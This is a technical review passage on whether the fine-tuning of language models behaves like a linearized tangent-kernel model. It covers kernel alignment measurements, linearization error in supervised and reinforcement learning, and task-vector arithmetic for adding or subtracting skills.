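The results in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* support a narrower claim than the title makes, roughly that a strong penalty makes the fine-tuning of RoBERTa more linear. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state in an appendix that their linearity analysis applies only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, which most people don't use. The theorems assume squared loss and gradient descent, while the experiments use cross-entropy and a variant of Adam. The models in the experiments are also small.

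Malladi and colleagues have better evidence that linearization can describe ordinary fine-tuning, because they tested runs without a penalty and reported the failures. Papers that cite their work often omit its conditions. Zheng and Proutiere cite it as empirical support for the linear approximation in pretrained language models, without mentioning prompts or the tasks where it failed. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) describes the finding more carefully, as kernel behavior "under specific conditions on prompts and training scale". It also includes its own check on a model with 8 billion weights.

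For a sentiment classifier with a sensible prompt and a few dozen examples, an overseer could reasonably use the kernel at the pretrained weights to estimate, before fine-tuning begins, the model's accuracy after fine-tuning. For a task like TREC, the same estimate would be far too low.

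## Fine-tuning language models with billions of parameters

RoBERTa-base is small enough for researchers to compute its tangent kernel before and after fine-tuning on many tasks. Each kernel entry is a sum over all the weights, so the kernel takes more computation for a model with 8 billion weights, 64 times as many as RoBERTa-base. To judge whether such a model stays in the lazy regime, researchers therefore compute the kernel on only about a hundred inputs, approximate it, or just measure how far the weights moved.

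Results on supervised fine-tuning seem to conflict. In some runs, the kernel's alignment with its starting value stays above 0.99. In others, the post-hoc linearization predicts the fine-tuned model's words worse than random guessing would. The runs differ in length and data, and the studies measured different things.

### Kernel alignment above 0.99

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the broadest set of kernel measurements in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They wanted to find general training examples that would help a model with specialized tasks in medicine, finance, law or psychology. Their method scores each candidate by its kernel value with a set of specialized examples, using the kernel from before the main fine-tuning run. The scores are reliable only if that kernel remains a good approximation during training, so they measured how much it changed.

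The experiment compared LoRA, full fine-tuning and IA3, which multiplies activations by learned factors, on four models. The kernel was computed on 100 sentences from a financial sentiment task, before fine-tuning and after each epoch. The table gives the alignment between the starting kernel and the kernel after ten epochs.

| Model | LoRA | IA3 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.9991 | 0.9988 | 0.9961 |
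| Qwen3-8B | 0.9975 | 1.0000 | 0.9853 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.9989 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |
| Hermes3-8B | 0.9915 | 0.9992 | 0.9883 |

Full fine-tuning changed the kernel most in all four models. Some larger changes also occurred during training. With LoRA, Llama's alignment was 0.959 after the first epoch and returned to 0.999 after the second. On medical questions, Qwen's alignment with LoRA fell from 0.999 after one epoch to an average of 0.979 after ten, and the three runs differed considerably. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama on the financial task for 50 epochs, the alignment stayed above 0.997 at two step sizes. Training diverged at a third step size, a hundred times the usual one.

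The paper gives run lengths in epochs, which can be misleading for small datasets. If the ten-epoch runs used the settings of the paper's main experiments, with 1,000 specialized examples in batches of 256, they lasted only about 40 steps.

It is also unclear how well the measured kernel represents the exact one. A language model has one output for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, which makes the exact kernel very expensive. Wang and colleagues instead add up all the outputs and take the gradient of the sum:

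K̃(x, x′) = ∇(Σₖ fₖ(x))·∇(Σₖ fₖ(x′)).

The approximate kernel equals the exact kernel plus cross terms between different outputs. They argue that the cross terms are small because gradients of different outputs are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.02. But the number of cross terms grows with the square of the number of outputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and gradients of equal length, cross terms of that size would add up to about 2,500 times the exact terms.

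The sum has another problem if the outputs are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, because adding the same amount to every score changes the sum but not the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues do report rank correlations of 0.957 to 0.999 between the entries of the approximate and standard kernels. This is good evidence that the approximation can rank training examples, but it is weaker evidence that the kernel governing the model's predictions stayed constant, if they used the same approximation to measure stability.

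### What high alignment can hide

In the two-input example, the alignment was 0.95 even though the linearization missed 90% of the output. A value of 0.99 allows less change, but a theorem by Wang and colleagues shows that the remaining change can still matter. If the alignment never falls below 1 − ε, training follows the initial kernel at a varying speed, plus a disturbance of relative size at most

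√(2ε)/(1 − ε).

For an alignment of 0.99, this is about 14% of the size of the whole kernel. The initial kernel has a much smaller effect in directions with small eigenvalues, so the disturbance could be larger than the original effect in those directions.

The kernels before and after fine-tuning can be almost perfectly aligned even when the model fits the task's labels much faster afterwards. Suppose there are 100 sentences, half positive and half negative. Before fine-tuning, the kernel is 1 for each sentence with itself and 0.6 for every pair of different sentences. Fine-tuning changes the value to 0.65 for pairs with the same label and 0.55 for pairs with opposite labels. The alignment between the two kernels is 0.997, but the eigenvalue for the pattern that separates positive from negative sentences has risen from 0.4 to 5.35, so the model now fits these labels about 13 times as fast.

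Alignment does not reflect this because both kernels consist mostly of the similarity that all the sentences share. Centering the two matrices removes the shared part and lowers the alignment to 0.63.

Real kernels can be just as lopsided. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* reports that, in three language models including LLaMA 3-8B, the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues was only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest one, compared with 1.7 times in the made-up case before fine-tuning. An uncentered alignment above 0.99 therefore rules out a wholesale change in the kernel, but a large change in the few directions that a task depends on could go unnoticed.

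### Small weight changes in LLaMA 3-8B

The same paper proposes saving memory by training on gradients from only some of the token positions. Its theory assumes that fine-tuning is lazy, and an appendix tests this assumption on LLaMA 3-8B. The first test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Fine-tuning changed the weights as a whole by less than 0.8% of their original size. In the attention mechanism, the matrices that carry content between positions changed by about 1%, while those that set how much each position attends to the others changed by 0.2% to 0.5%.

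This small change had a large effect. The pretrained model answered 57% of the BoolQ questions correctly, and full fine-tuning raised this to 74%.

A small overall change in the weights can still be large for particular inputs. If a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix stretches its input equally in every direction, a change of 0.8% of the matrix's norm that falls entirely on one direction alters the stretch in that direction by 51%. Fine-tuning updates are probably less concentrated than this, but the overall percentage doesn't show how concentrated they are. Weight drift also doesn't measure how quickly the gradients change, which the laziness criterion κ includes. The paper calls small drift "only indirect evidence for linearity".

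Its second check therefore compared kernels before and after fine-tuning, at four depths in the network and five token positions. These runs used gradients from 100 positions. The second task, ARC-Challenge, consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Task | When | Lowest alignment | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | after fine-tuning | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| ARC-Challenge | after epoch 1 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.972 |
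| ARC-Challenge | after epoch 4 | 0.922 | 0.944 | 0.972 |

Nearly all of the kernel's measured change on ARC-Challenge happened in the first epoch. The paper concludes that the kernel moves early in training by an amount that depends on the task, and describes its theory as "a predictive design model rather than an exact description". That is a fair reading, but the later epochs are less conclusive than they look, because every comparison was with the pretrained kernel, and a kernel can keep rotating while staying at the same angle from its starting point. Comparing epoch 1 directly with epoch 4 would better test whether the kernel had settled.

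These kernels also differ from the full tangent kernel. Each entry is the inner product of the model's activations on two inputs, at one layer and one position. This is the right kernel for training a new linear output on top of that layer. It shows whether the same inputs still have similar activations, but not how training would change those activations.

### First-order errors for models of up to 34 billion parameters

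*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) reports the first-order error for the largest models for which one has been published. Zhang, Duan and Zhang replaced the model with its first-order expansion to estimate how it would perform after training on different sets of tasks, without training it each time.

| Model | Error on SST-2 | Error on coin flips |
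|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.0076 | 0.0065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.0075 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.00077 | 0.0015 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.00074 | 0.00085 |

These tiny errors probably have little to do with fine-tuning, although the accompanying text presents them as evidence for linearizing around pretrained weights. The paper treats the SST-2 film reviews and the coin-flip puzzles as in-context tasks, meaning that the model reads a few solved examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. For such tasks, the method expands the output in the embeddings of the prompt. The errors therefore most likely show that swapping the examples in a prompt changes the output almost linearly. That would be useful to know about prompts, but the model could still be far from linear in its weights.

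The paper also reports average errors for settings where the weights do change, including 1.0% for an image classifier, 2.4% for a small transformer doing modular arithmetic and 0.4% for simulated robot control. These percentages are relative to the model's whole output. If training moves a score from 10 to 10.5 and the linearization predicts 10.4, the error is about 1% of the output but 20% of the change from training. A linearization can therefore have a small error relative to the output and still describe poorly what the model learned.

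### Assuming lazy training without needing it

Some papers rely on lazy fine-tuning mainly to justify a method. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, choose which worked solutions from a stronger model a student model should learn to imitate. They want solutions on which the student's loss will fall quickly, so they estimate the rate

ρ = ‖∇L‖²/L

at the student's starting weights, where L is the loss. They assume that during training this rate never falls below some fixed fraction of its starting value, and describe the assumption as consistent with the lazy behavior "often observed" in fine-tuning. They also derive it for the fixed-kernel case and report an empirical check.

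This selection method's assumption is much weaker than assuming a fixed kernel. In the worked example with three weights, ρ is twice the kernel value on e₁, so it rises from 0.02 to about 4 during training. The assumption holds there even though the linearization fails badly, so even strong results from the method would not show that the student's training was lazy.

The data selection method of Wang and colleagues also requires the kernel only to rank examples usefully. Their selected examples raised Llama's average score on eight specialized tasks from 67.9 to 76.6, while training on the specialized examples alone raised it only to 68.7. Part of the gain came from an earlier filtering step that compares activations without using the kernel. On a task about legal contracts, filtering alone gave a score of 64.6, and adding the kernel raised it to 70.6.

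### Behavior can change long before features do

If fine-tuning begins lazily, a model's behavior should change while its features change little. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, where they knew exactly which structure the model had to learn.

The grammar builds a sequence in levels. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols below it, each of those expands into two more, and so on down to the model's input tokens. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. Luo and colleagues pretrained the model on the whole grammar, then deleted half of the expansions and continued training on sequences that used only the other half.

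They tracked how often the model still produced deleted expansions when it generated text, and whether it still understood them. To test understanding, they replaced an allowed expansion in the context with a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal activations. If the model treats the two expansions as synonyms, the activations should be nearly the same.

The model soon stopped producing deleted expansions, starting with those at the lowest level of the grammar. But long afterwards, its activations still represented deleted and allowed expansions as synonyms, and it could still use deleted ones in the context to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

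The number of steps before the behavior disappeared was proportional to 1/η, where η is the step size, and the number before the representations changed was proportional to 1/η². We would expect this if the data push the behavior in a consistent direction while random noise in the updates moves the representations. After T steps, a consistent push moves the weights a distance of about ηT, but a random walk moves them only about η√T. Covering a fixed distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η for the push and 1/η² for the random walk. Cutting the step size to a tenth makes the behavior take ten times as long to disappear and the later change in the representations take a hundred times as long.

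Weight decay made the representations change sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the change. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a transformer that they pretrained on text in two languages and fine-tuned on one of them.

The first phase fits a linear model with fixed features. Luo and colleagues used such a model to calculate the size of the first training signal, which matched the order in which the expansions disappeared. Because of the second phase, a linearization that works early in a run can fail later. After safety training, a model that has stopped producing an unwanted kind of output may still have the features that produced it, so a behavioral test alone cannot show that training removed them.

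### Larger steps change features more

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared features before and after supervised fine-tuning in four language models with about a billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each model on a dataset of conversations, using several step sizes. For a given layer, they found the main directions in which its activations varied before and after fine-tuning, and measured the average angle between the two sets of directions.

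They compared runs at the same training loss, so that a run with larger steps would not look different merely because it had learned more. At any given loss, larger steps had rotated the features further. Models trained with larger steps also lost more of their general abilities, measured on six tasks unrelated to the conversations.

Rofin and colleagues examined the first 100 updates of OLMo 1. Moving further along an update rotated the features in proportion to the distance, but the loss fell by less and less. Doubling the step size therefore doubles the rotation per step but less than doubles the drop in loss, so a run with large steps accumulates more rotation in reaching the same loss.

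The researchers describe runs with small steps as lazy. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the smaller angles between activations and did not build a linearized model to test it. Those angles don't measure how far the network's outputs are from the linearized model's.

Their results and those of Luo and colleagues can both be right, even though the features in these models rotated fastest at the very start of fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues compared activations in the fine-tuned model with activations in the original one, while Luo and colleagues compared two inputs within the same fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning rotates the activations for both inputs together, the activations move away from those in the original model, but the fine-tuned model still represents the inputs as synonyms.

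### How pretraining sets the regime

The initial weights matter as well as the step size. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyze their effect in diagonal linear networks. In these networks, the coefficient of each input feature is the difference between two products, each multiplying weights from two layers. The network can only represent linear functions of its input, but its training can be lazy or can learn features, depending on the initial weights.

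When there are fewer fine-tuning examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that gradient flow chooses the one with the lowest total cost, and that the cost of using a feature depends on a quantity k, which is different for each feature:

k = (2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ²)².

Here β is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and γ is the size of the output weights when fine-tuning begins. λ measures the relative scale of the two layers before pretraining, and is close to −1 when the first layer is much smaller than the second. For large k, the penalty grows with the square of the coefficient, which spreads the solution over many features, as lazy training does. For small k, the penalty grows almost in proportion to the coefficient, which favors solutions with few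 features.

For example, let c be close to zero, λ = 0 and γ = 0.1. A feature with β = 1 after pretraining has k ≈ 4, and a feature that pretraining left unused has k = 0.0001. In fine-tuning, a coefficient of 1 then incurs a penalty of about 0.23 on the first feature and 2.5 on the second. Fine-tuning therefore strongly favors solutions that reuse pretrained features, even though other solutions could fit the new data.

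Different initial weights lead to four regimes.

| Regime | Does the solution depend on pretraining? | Does fine-tuning learn features? |
|---|---|---|
| I | no | yes |
| II | yes | no |
| III | no | no |
| IV | yes | yes |

There is a trade-off between depending on pretraining and learning new features, because a large k makes a feature easy to reuse but also makes its training lazier. The fourth regime is a compromise between the two, and a smaller first layer helps the network reach it. This regime does best on tasks that need some, but not all, of the pretrained features.

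A pretrained model is not automatically lazy, and it can rely heavily on its pretraining while still changing its features. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affected generalization in residual networks on images and in transformers on modular arithmetic, but they did not test large language models. Their theory also assumes that the output weights are replaced before fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning a language model normally keeps them.

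### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers that receive a high reward more likely. With verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing the final number with a known solution. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

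*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that lazy training could explain the disagreement. A lazy model can only reweight its existing features, so it should improve quickly on problems that suit those features and slowly on the rest, unless training lasts long enough to change them.

They first tried this on handwritten digits. They pretrained a network on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then rewarded it for naming digits correctly. Coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one of several attempts is correct, fell during reinforcement learning when the network started from the pretrained weights, but not when it started from random ones. With more uneven pretraining data, the network took longer to learn the rare digits, and its initial kernel was less aligned with their labels.

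Nguyen and colleagues took public language models before and after fine-tuning and computed the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its post-hoc linearization.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Training | KL divergence | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | supervised | 17.95 | 69.5% |
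| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement, math | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | reinforcement, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | reinforcement, math | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | reinforcement, math | 0.052 | 79.3% |

The linearization fails completely for supervised fine-tuning. These models choose among roughly 150,000 tokens, so if the figures are averages per token in natural logarithms, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 11.9. Both linearizations would then do worse than random guessing. For reinforcement learning, a divergence of 0.042 would correspond to the fine-tuned model giving a word 90% probability and the linearization giving it 79%. At a divergence of 0.125, the linearization would give that word 69%.

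The two models trained from Qwen3-8B-Base are the most informative pair because they share a starting point. Supervised training left 69.5% of the weights unchanged, a larger share than in two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, yet the supervised model's linearization was the worst in the table. The share of unchanged weights therefore predicts linearity no better than the average distance the weights moved.

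This evidence has an important gap because the table does not give the divergence between each fine-tuned model and its starting model. If reinforcement learning hardly changed a model's predictions, the model's linearization would score close to zero even if it captured none of the change. Nguyen and colleagues also compared public checkpoints whose data, step sizes and run lengths differ, so the contrast may be due as much to the amount of training as to the kind.

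Nguyen and colleagues also found that features rotated less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they computed the tangent kernel of some layers on 256 examples, and its entries changed little under reinforcement learning but substantially under supervised fine-tuning. The substantial change differs from the stable kernels that Wang and colleagues found, but the difference may be smaller than it seems, because Nguyen and colleagues measured the relative change in each entry, which, unlike alignment, also counts growth of the whole kernel.

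They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on hard math problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps. The linearization began to break down as the model learned to solve more of the problems it previously couldn't and forgot how to solve some easier ones. If this pattern is general, a linearization around the starting weights is least reliable when a model is gaining new abilities, which is when an overseer would most want it to work. However, this evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model on one kind of task.

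### What each step of reinforcement learning does

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, uses the tangent kernel differently. He does not assume that it stays fixed, and instead asks what the kernel at each moment implies for the next step. A language model computes a feature vector φ from the text so far and multiplies it by an output matrix W to get a score for each token. The kernel then splits into two parts:

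K = (φ·φ′) I + W J J′ᵀ Wᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and J contains the derivatives of φ with respect to the weights below the output matrix. The first part is the effect of training the output matrix, and the second is the effect of training everything below it.

The first part of the kernel separates contexts only crudely. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, feature vectors from different texts had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. Suppose the model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, writes the first one and earns a reward. Training pushes the words' scores by amounts proportional to 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Because the feature vectors are so similar, the first part of the kernel applies much of the same push in other contexts, whether or not the first word suits them. The model usually writes words that already have high probability, so rewarding them makes its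 predictions more confident. Tomihari suggests this is one reason models give less varied answers after reinforcement learning.

Training can distinguish between contexts only through the second part of the kernel, which contains W. Tomihari found that W reached its final value sooner than the other weights. This suggests that the kernel changes during training but doesn't show by how much, because Tomihari scaled the change in each group of weights by its own final size.

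His analysis requires only local linearity, the weakest of the three claims about training. Small step sizes and limits on gradient size make this assumption reasonable. His analysis neither confirms nor contradicts the hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues, which concerns the whole training run.

### What remains unmeasured

The largest models for which these studies measured a kernel or an output gap after changing the weights have about 8 billion parameters. The errors reported for models with 13 and 34 billion parameters most likely concern changes to the prompt rather than the weights. None of the studies covers models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

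The more serious limitation is run length, because the high alignments come from runs on small datasets and the failed linearizations come from finished public models. None of these studies followed one large model through a long supervised run and recorded the kernel and the output gap at a series of steps. Those measurements would show whether the linearization fails gradually or soon after the start, how that depends on the step size, and how far ahead one can trust a forecast based on the first gradient.

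These studies also cover training methods unevenly. For full fine-tuning, the kernel alignments come from 100 sentences on a single task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found a substantial output gap for LoRA on RoBERTa, but these studies did not measure the LoRA gap on models with billions of weights. They also did not test whether the kernel stays fixed when the reward comes from human preferences instead of a program, although developers use that kind of training to make models safer.

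## Editing a model by adding and subtracting weight changes

A developer who has fine-tuned a model can save the change in its weights and reuse it. Subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights gives a task vector, which has one entry for each weight. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues found that simple arithmetic on these vectors often works, and the technique became known as task arithmetic. The edited weights are

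w = w₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …,

where w₀ stands for the pretrained weights, τ₁ and τ₂ are task vectors, and each α sets the strength of one edit. Adding a task vector gives the model a skill, and adding several combines skills. Subtracting a vector makes the model worse at the task. None of this requires further training.

Subtraction is the most interesting operation for oversight. A developer could train a copy of a model to show an unwanted behavior, compute the task vector, and subtract it from the original model's weights.

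In a linearized model, a weight change τ changes the output by ∇f(x; w₀)·τ. Adding two weight changes therefore adds their effects, and subtracting one has the opposite effect. Real networks would behave the same way if fine-tuning were lazy, which would explain these results.

### Testing the explanation on CLIP

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this explanation in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* using CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". The researchers fine-tuned the image-processing part of three CLIP models on eight tasks, including recognizing car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and types of land in satellite images.

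They then put the fine-tuned weights into the linearized model (post-hoc linearization) and, separately, trained the linearized model directly. The table gives average results over the eight tasks for ViT-B/32, the smallest of the three models. The second column gives accuracy after adding all eight task vectors, and the third gives that accuracy as a share of the accuracy with only the relevant task's vector added. For subtraction, they removed one task at a time, as strongly as possible while keeping at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet.

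| Model | Accuracy, all eight added (%) | Share of single-task accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the subtracted task (%) | ImageNet accuracy after subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no edit | 48.4 | – | 48.4 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 60.7 |
| Post-hoc linearization | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| Linearized training | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 | 60.8 |

On single tasks, the post-hoc linearization was much less accurate than the fine-tuned model at all three sizes, so fine-tuning CLIP was not lazy. Dividing the second column by the third gives rough accuracies of 70% for the linearization and 93% for the fine-tuned model. By this estimate, the linearization recovered only about half of the improvement over the pretrained model, and about 60% for ViT-L/14, the largest model.

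The results for addition show that the nonlinear part of the network plays a role when task vectors are combined, not only on single tasks. With the same eight task vectors, the actual network reached 71.4% and its linearization 57.1%, even though Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tuned the strength α separately for each.

Linearized training closed most of the single-task gap, reaching roughly 90% by the same estimate, and it beat ordinary fine-tuning at both addition and subtraction. The advantage in addition was smaller for ViT-L/14, where linearized training scored 88.5% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.1%. The advantage also depends on the linearized model being able to learn the tasks. With a vision transformer pretrained only to classify ImageNet photographs, linearized training scored 41.8% after addition, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 54.9%.

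A developer would also have to run the edited model in the last row of the table in its linearized form, which takes two to three times as much computation per answer. These results are a reason to build models that are linear in their weights, but they don't show that a linearized model describes an ordinary one well.

### Why adding up is not enough

The post-hoc linearization was worse than the fine-tuned network at the tasks themselves, yet subtraction worked better on it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain this with a property they call weight disentanglement. A model has it if each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs. For two tasks, this means that

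- on task 1's inputs, f(x; w₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; w₀ + α₁τ₁);
- on task 2's inputs, f(x; w₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; w₀ + α₂τ₂);
- on all other inputs, the output stays at f(x; w₀).

The disentanglement error ξ(α₁, α₂) measures how far a model is from this ideal. It is the rate at which adding the second task vector changes the predicted class on task 1 inputs, plus the rate at which adding the first vector changes it on task 2 inputs. The largest possible error is 2. If the second vector changes 4% of the predictions on task 1 and the first changes 7% of those on task 2, the error is 0.11.

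The error does not depend on whether the predictions are correct, so a pair of task vectors that do nothing scores a perfect 0. It also leaves out inputs that belong to neither task, where an edit could have side effects.

Linearity does not guarantee disentanglement. For an input x from task 1, the linearized model with both vectors added gives

f_lin(x; w₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·τ₁ + ∇f(x; w₀)·τ₂.

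With only the first vector, the last term is missing. The two outputs agree only if

∇f(x; w₀)·τ₂ = 0,

so the gradients on task 1's inputs must be perpendicular to task 2's vector. Linearity makes the effects of the two vectors add up, but doesn't confine them to the right inputs.

Suppose a linearized model has two weights, and each task has one input. The gradient of the output is (1, 0) on the first input and (0.6, 0.8) on the second. The weight change τ₁ = (1, 0) raises the first output by 1, as task 1 requires, and τ₂ = (−0.6, −0.8) lowers the second output by 1, as task 2 requires. Adding both changes to the weights raises the first output by only 0.4 and lowers the second by only 0.4. Each edit cancels 60% of the other's intended effect, even though the model is exactly linear.

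The number 0.6 is the tangent kernel between the two inputs. More generally, after linearized training with plain gradient descent, adding a task vector changes the model's output on another task's input by a weighted sum of kernel values between that input and the vector's training examples. The tasks stay separate if these kernel values are near zero or the weighted terms happen to cancel.

An experiment with random initial weights confirms that linearity isn't enough. Linearized training of a randomly initialized ViT-B/32 averaged 27.8% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the eight vectors gave 3.8%, less than the untrained network's 5.3%. So pretraining must create most of the separation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found signs of this in the pretrained kernel. In a linearized model trained on satellite images, the kernel's eigenvectors put much more weight on satellite images than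 on photographs of cars. This concentration was considerably weaker at random initialization.

Linearity is not necessary either, because a network's output can change in a highly nonlinear way with each task vector, as long as it changes only on inputs from that vector's task. The ordinary CLIP models had a low disentanglement error close to the pretrained weights, which explains why task arithmetic works on them at all. The error grew when α exceeded 1.

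### Training task vectors to stay separate

The perpendicularity condition suggests adding a penalty during fine-tuning, so that a new task vector has little effect on other tasks' inputs. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, found a way to do this without those inputs. In a linearized model with a single output, the average squared effect of τ₂ on task 1's inputs is

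τ₂ᵀ G₁ τ₂, where G₁ = average of ∇f(x; w₀) ∇f(x; w₀)ᵀ over task 1's inputs.

Whoever holds the data for task 1 can compute G₁ once and share it instead of the data. But for a model with 100 million weights, G₁ would have 10¹⁶ entries, so Porrello and colleagues approximate it with two much smaller matrices per layer. One summarizes the activations entering the layer, and the other summarizes the gradients at its output. Computing the matrices for all eight image tasks took about four minutes.

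They tested the method on the same eight image tasks and on six language tasks with T5-base, a small Google language model. The table gives accuracy after adding all the task vectors, with the strength α tuned for each method. The number in brackets is that accuracy as a share of single-task accuracy.

| Method | ViT-B/32, eight image tasks (%) | T5-base, six language tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 90.9 | 85.9 |
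| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.5 (80.4) | 75.7 (87.7) |
| Linearized training | 78.8 (89.9) | 76.9 (92.8) |
| Linearized training, penalty without other tasks' data | 86.0 (97.8) | 78.7 (98.9) |
| Linearized training, penalty with other tasks' data | 85.6 (98.2) | 81.3 (100) |

On images, the penalty removed most of the interference and made the strength of the edits matter much less. At α = 1, adding the eight vectors from ordinary fine-tuning gave 32.0%, well below the pretrained model, while adding the penalized vectors gave 85.8%. Porrello and colleagues used a larger step size than earlier work, but this does not explain the improvement, because the same settings without the penalty gave only 75.2%.

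The improvement on language was much smaller, less than two points over plain linearized training. The 98.9% in brackets is relative to single-task models trained in the same restricted way, which must have averaged about 80%, compared with 85.9% for ordinary fine-tuned models. The penalty nearly eliminated interference, partly by limiting what each task vector could learn. All six tasks involve judging whether one text follows from another, so the results provide little evidence about combining very different skills in a language model. They also provide no evidence about subtracting a behavior.

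A second method runs into the same problem with single-task accuracy. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune the actual network and add a penalty for each weight matrix,

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²,

where ΔW is the change in the matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty pushes the columns of ΔW to be perpendicular to each other and to have length 1. The idea is that vectors built from such matrices for different tasks will tend to be perpendicular to each other as well.

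Their proof assumes that the changes for different tasks behave like independent random matrices. It also replaces the gradient on each of a task's inputs with the direction of that task's vector, which can hide interference. Suppose task 1 has two inputs with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its task vector is (1, 0). Task 2's vector, (0, 1), is perpendicular to task 1's, but adding it raises the output on task 1's first input by 1 and lowers the output on the second by 1.

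In CLIP experiments, the penalty raised accuracy after addition from 70.3% to 73.4% on ViT-B/32 and from 84.1% to 88.2% on ViT-L/14. The combined model's accuracy as a share of single-task accuracy rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9% and from 89.2% to 100.1%. Liu and colleagues interpret a share of 100% as almost no interference. But these figures imply that average single-task accuracy on ViT-B/32 fell from about 91% to 78%. If it had stayed at 91%, the combined model's share would have been about 81%, so most of the apparent gain in separation comes from weaker single-task models.

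The method's main advantage is that it adds little training time. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 on car models took 158 minutes normally, 177 with the penalty and 281 with linearized training. All of Liu and colleagues' experiments used CLIP, so they provide no evidence about language models.

### What subtraction removes

Judged by accuracy, subtraction now works very well on images. With Porrello and colleagues' penalty, ViT-B/32's accuracy on the subtracted task fell to 3.4%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.4%. The pretrained model had scored 48.4% on these tasks, so subtraction reversed the effect of fine-tuning and also suppressed abilities learned in pretraining.

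But 3.4% is below the roughly 5% that networks with random weights scored on the same eight tasks. A model that had lost all information about the classes would be expected to score about 5% too. A lower score can mean that the model still distinguishes the classes and now avoids the correct one. It could also have other causes, such as the model always naming a rare class, and an average over eight tasks cannot show which explanation is right. Still, the lowest possible accuracy is the wrong target for removal.

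In a linearized model, whose features never change, subtracting a task vector only slightly delays relearning the task. Suppose adding the vector removes all the model's initial errors on the task's training data, under squared loss. Subtracting it then doubles those errors. If someone trains the model on the task again, each pattern of errors shrinks at the same rate as before, because the kernel has not changed. Reducing a pattern to 1% of its size at the pretrained weights takes 4.6/Λ units of time from those weights, where Λ is the pattern's kernel eigenvalue, and 5.3/Λ after subtraction, which is only 15% longer.

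This calculation doesn't apply to an ordinary network, whose features can change when its weights do. Accuracy on the target task and on ImageNet can't show whether the features have changed. Luo and colleagues found that in small transformers, a behavior can disappear long before the features behind it do. A more informative test would be to retrain the edited model briefly on the subtracted task and check whether it improves faster than a model that never had the skill.

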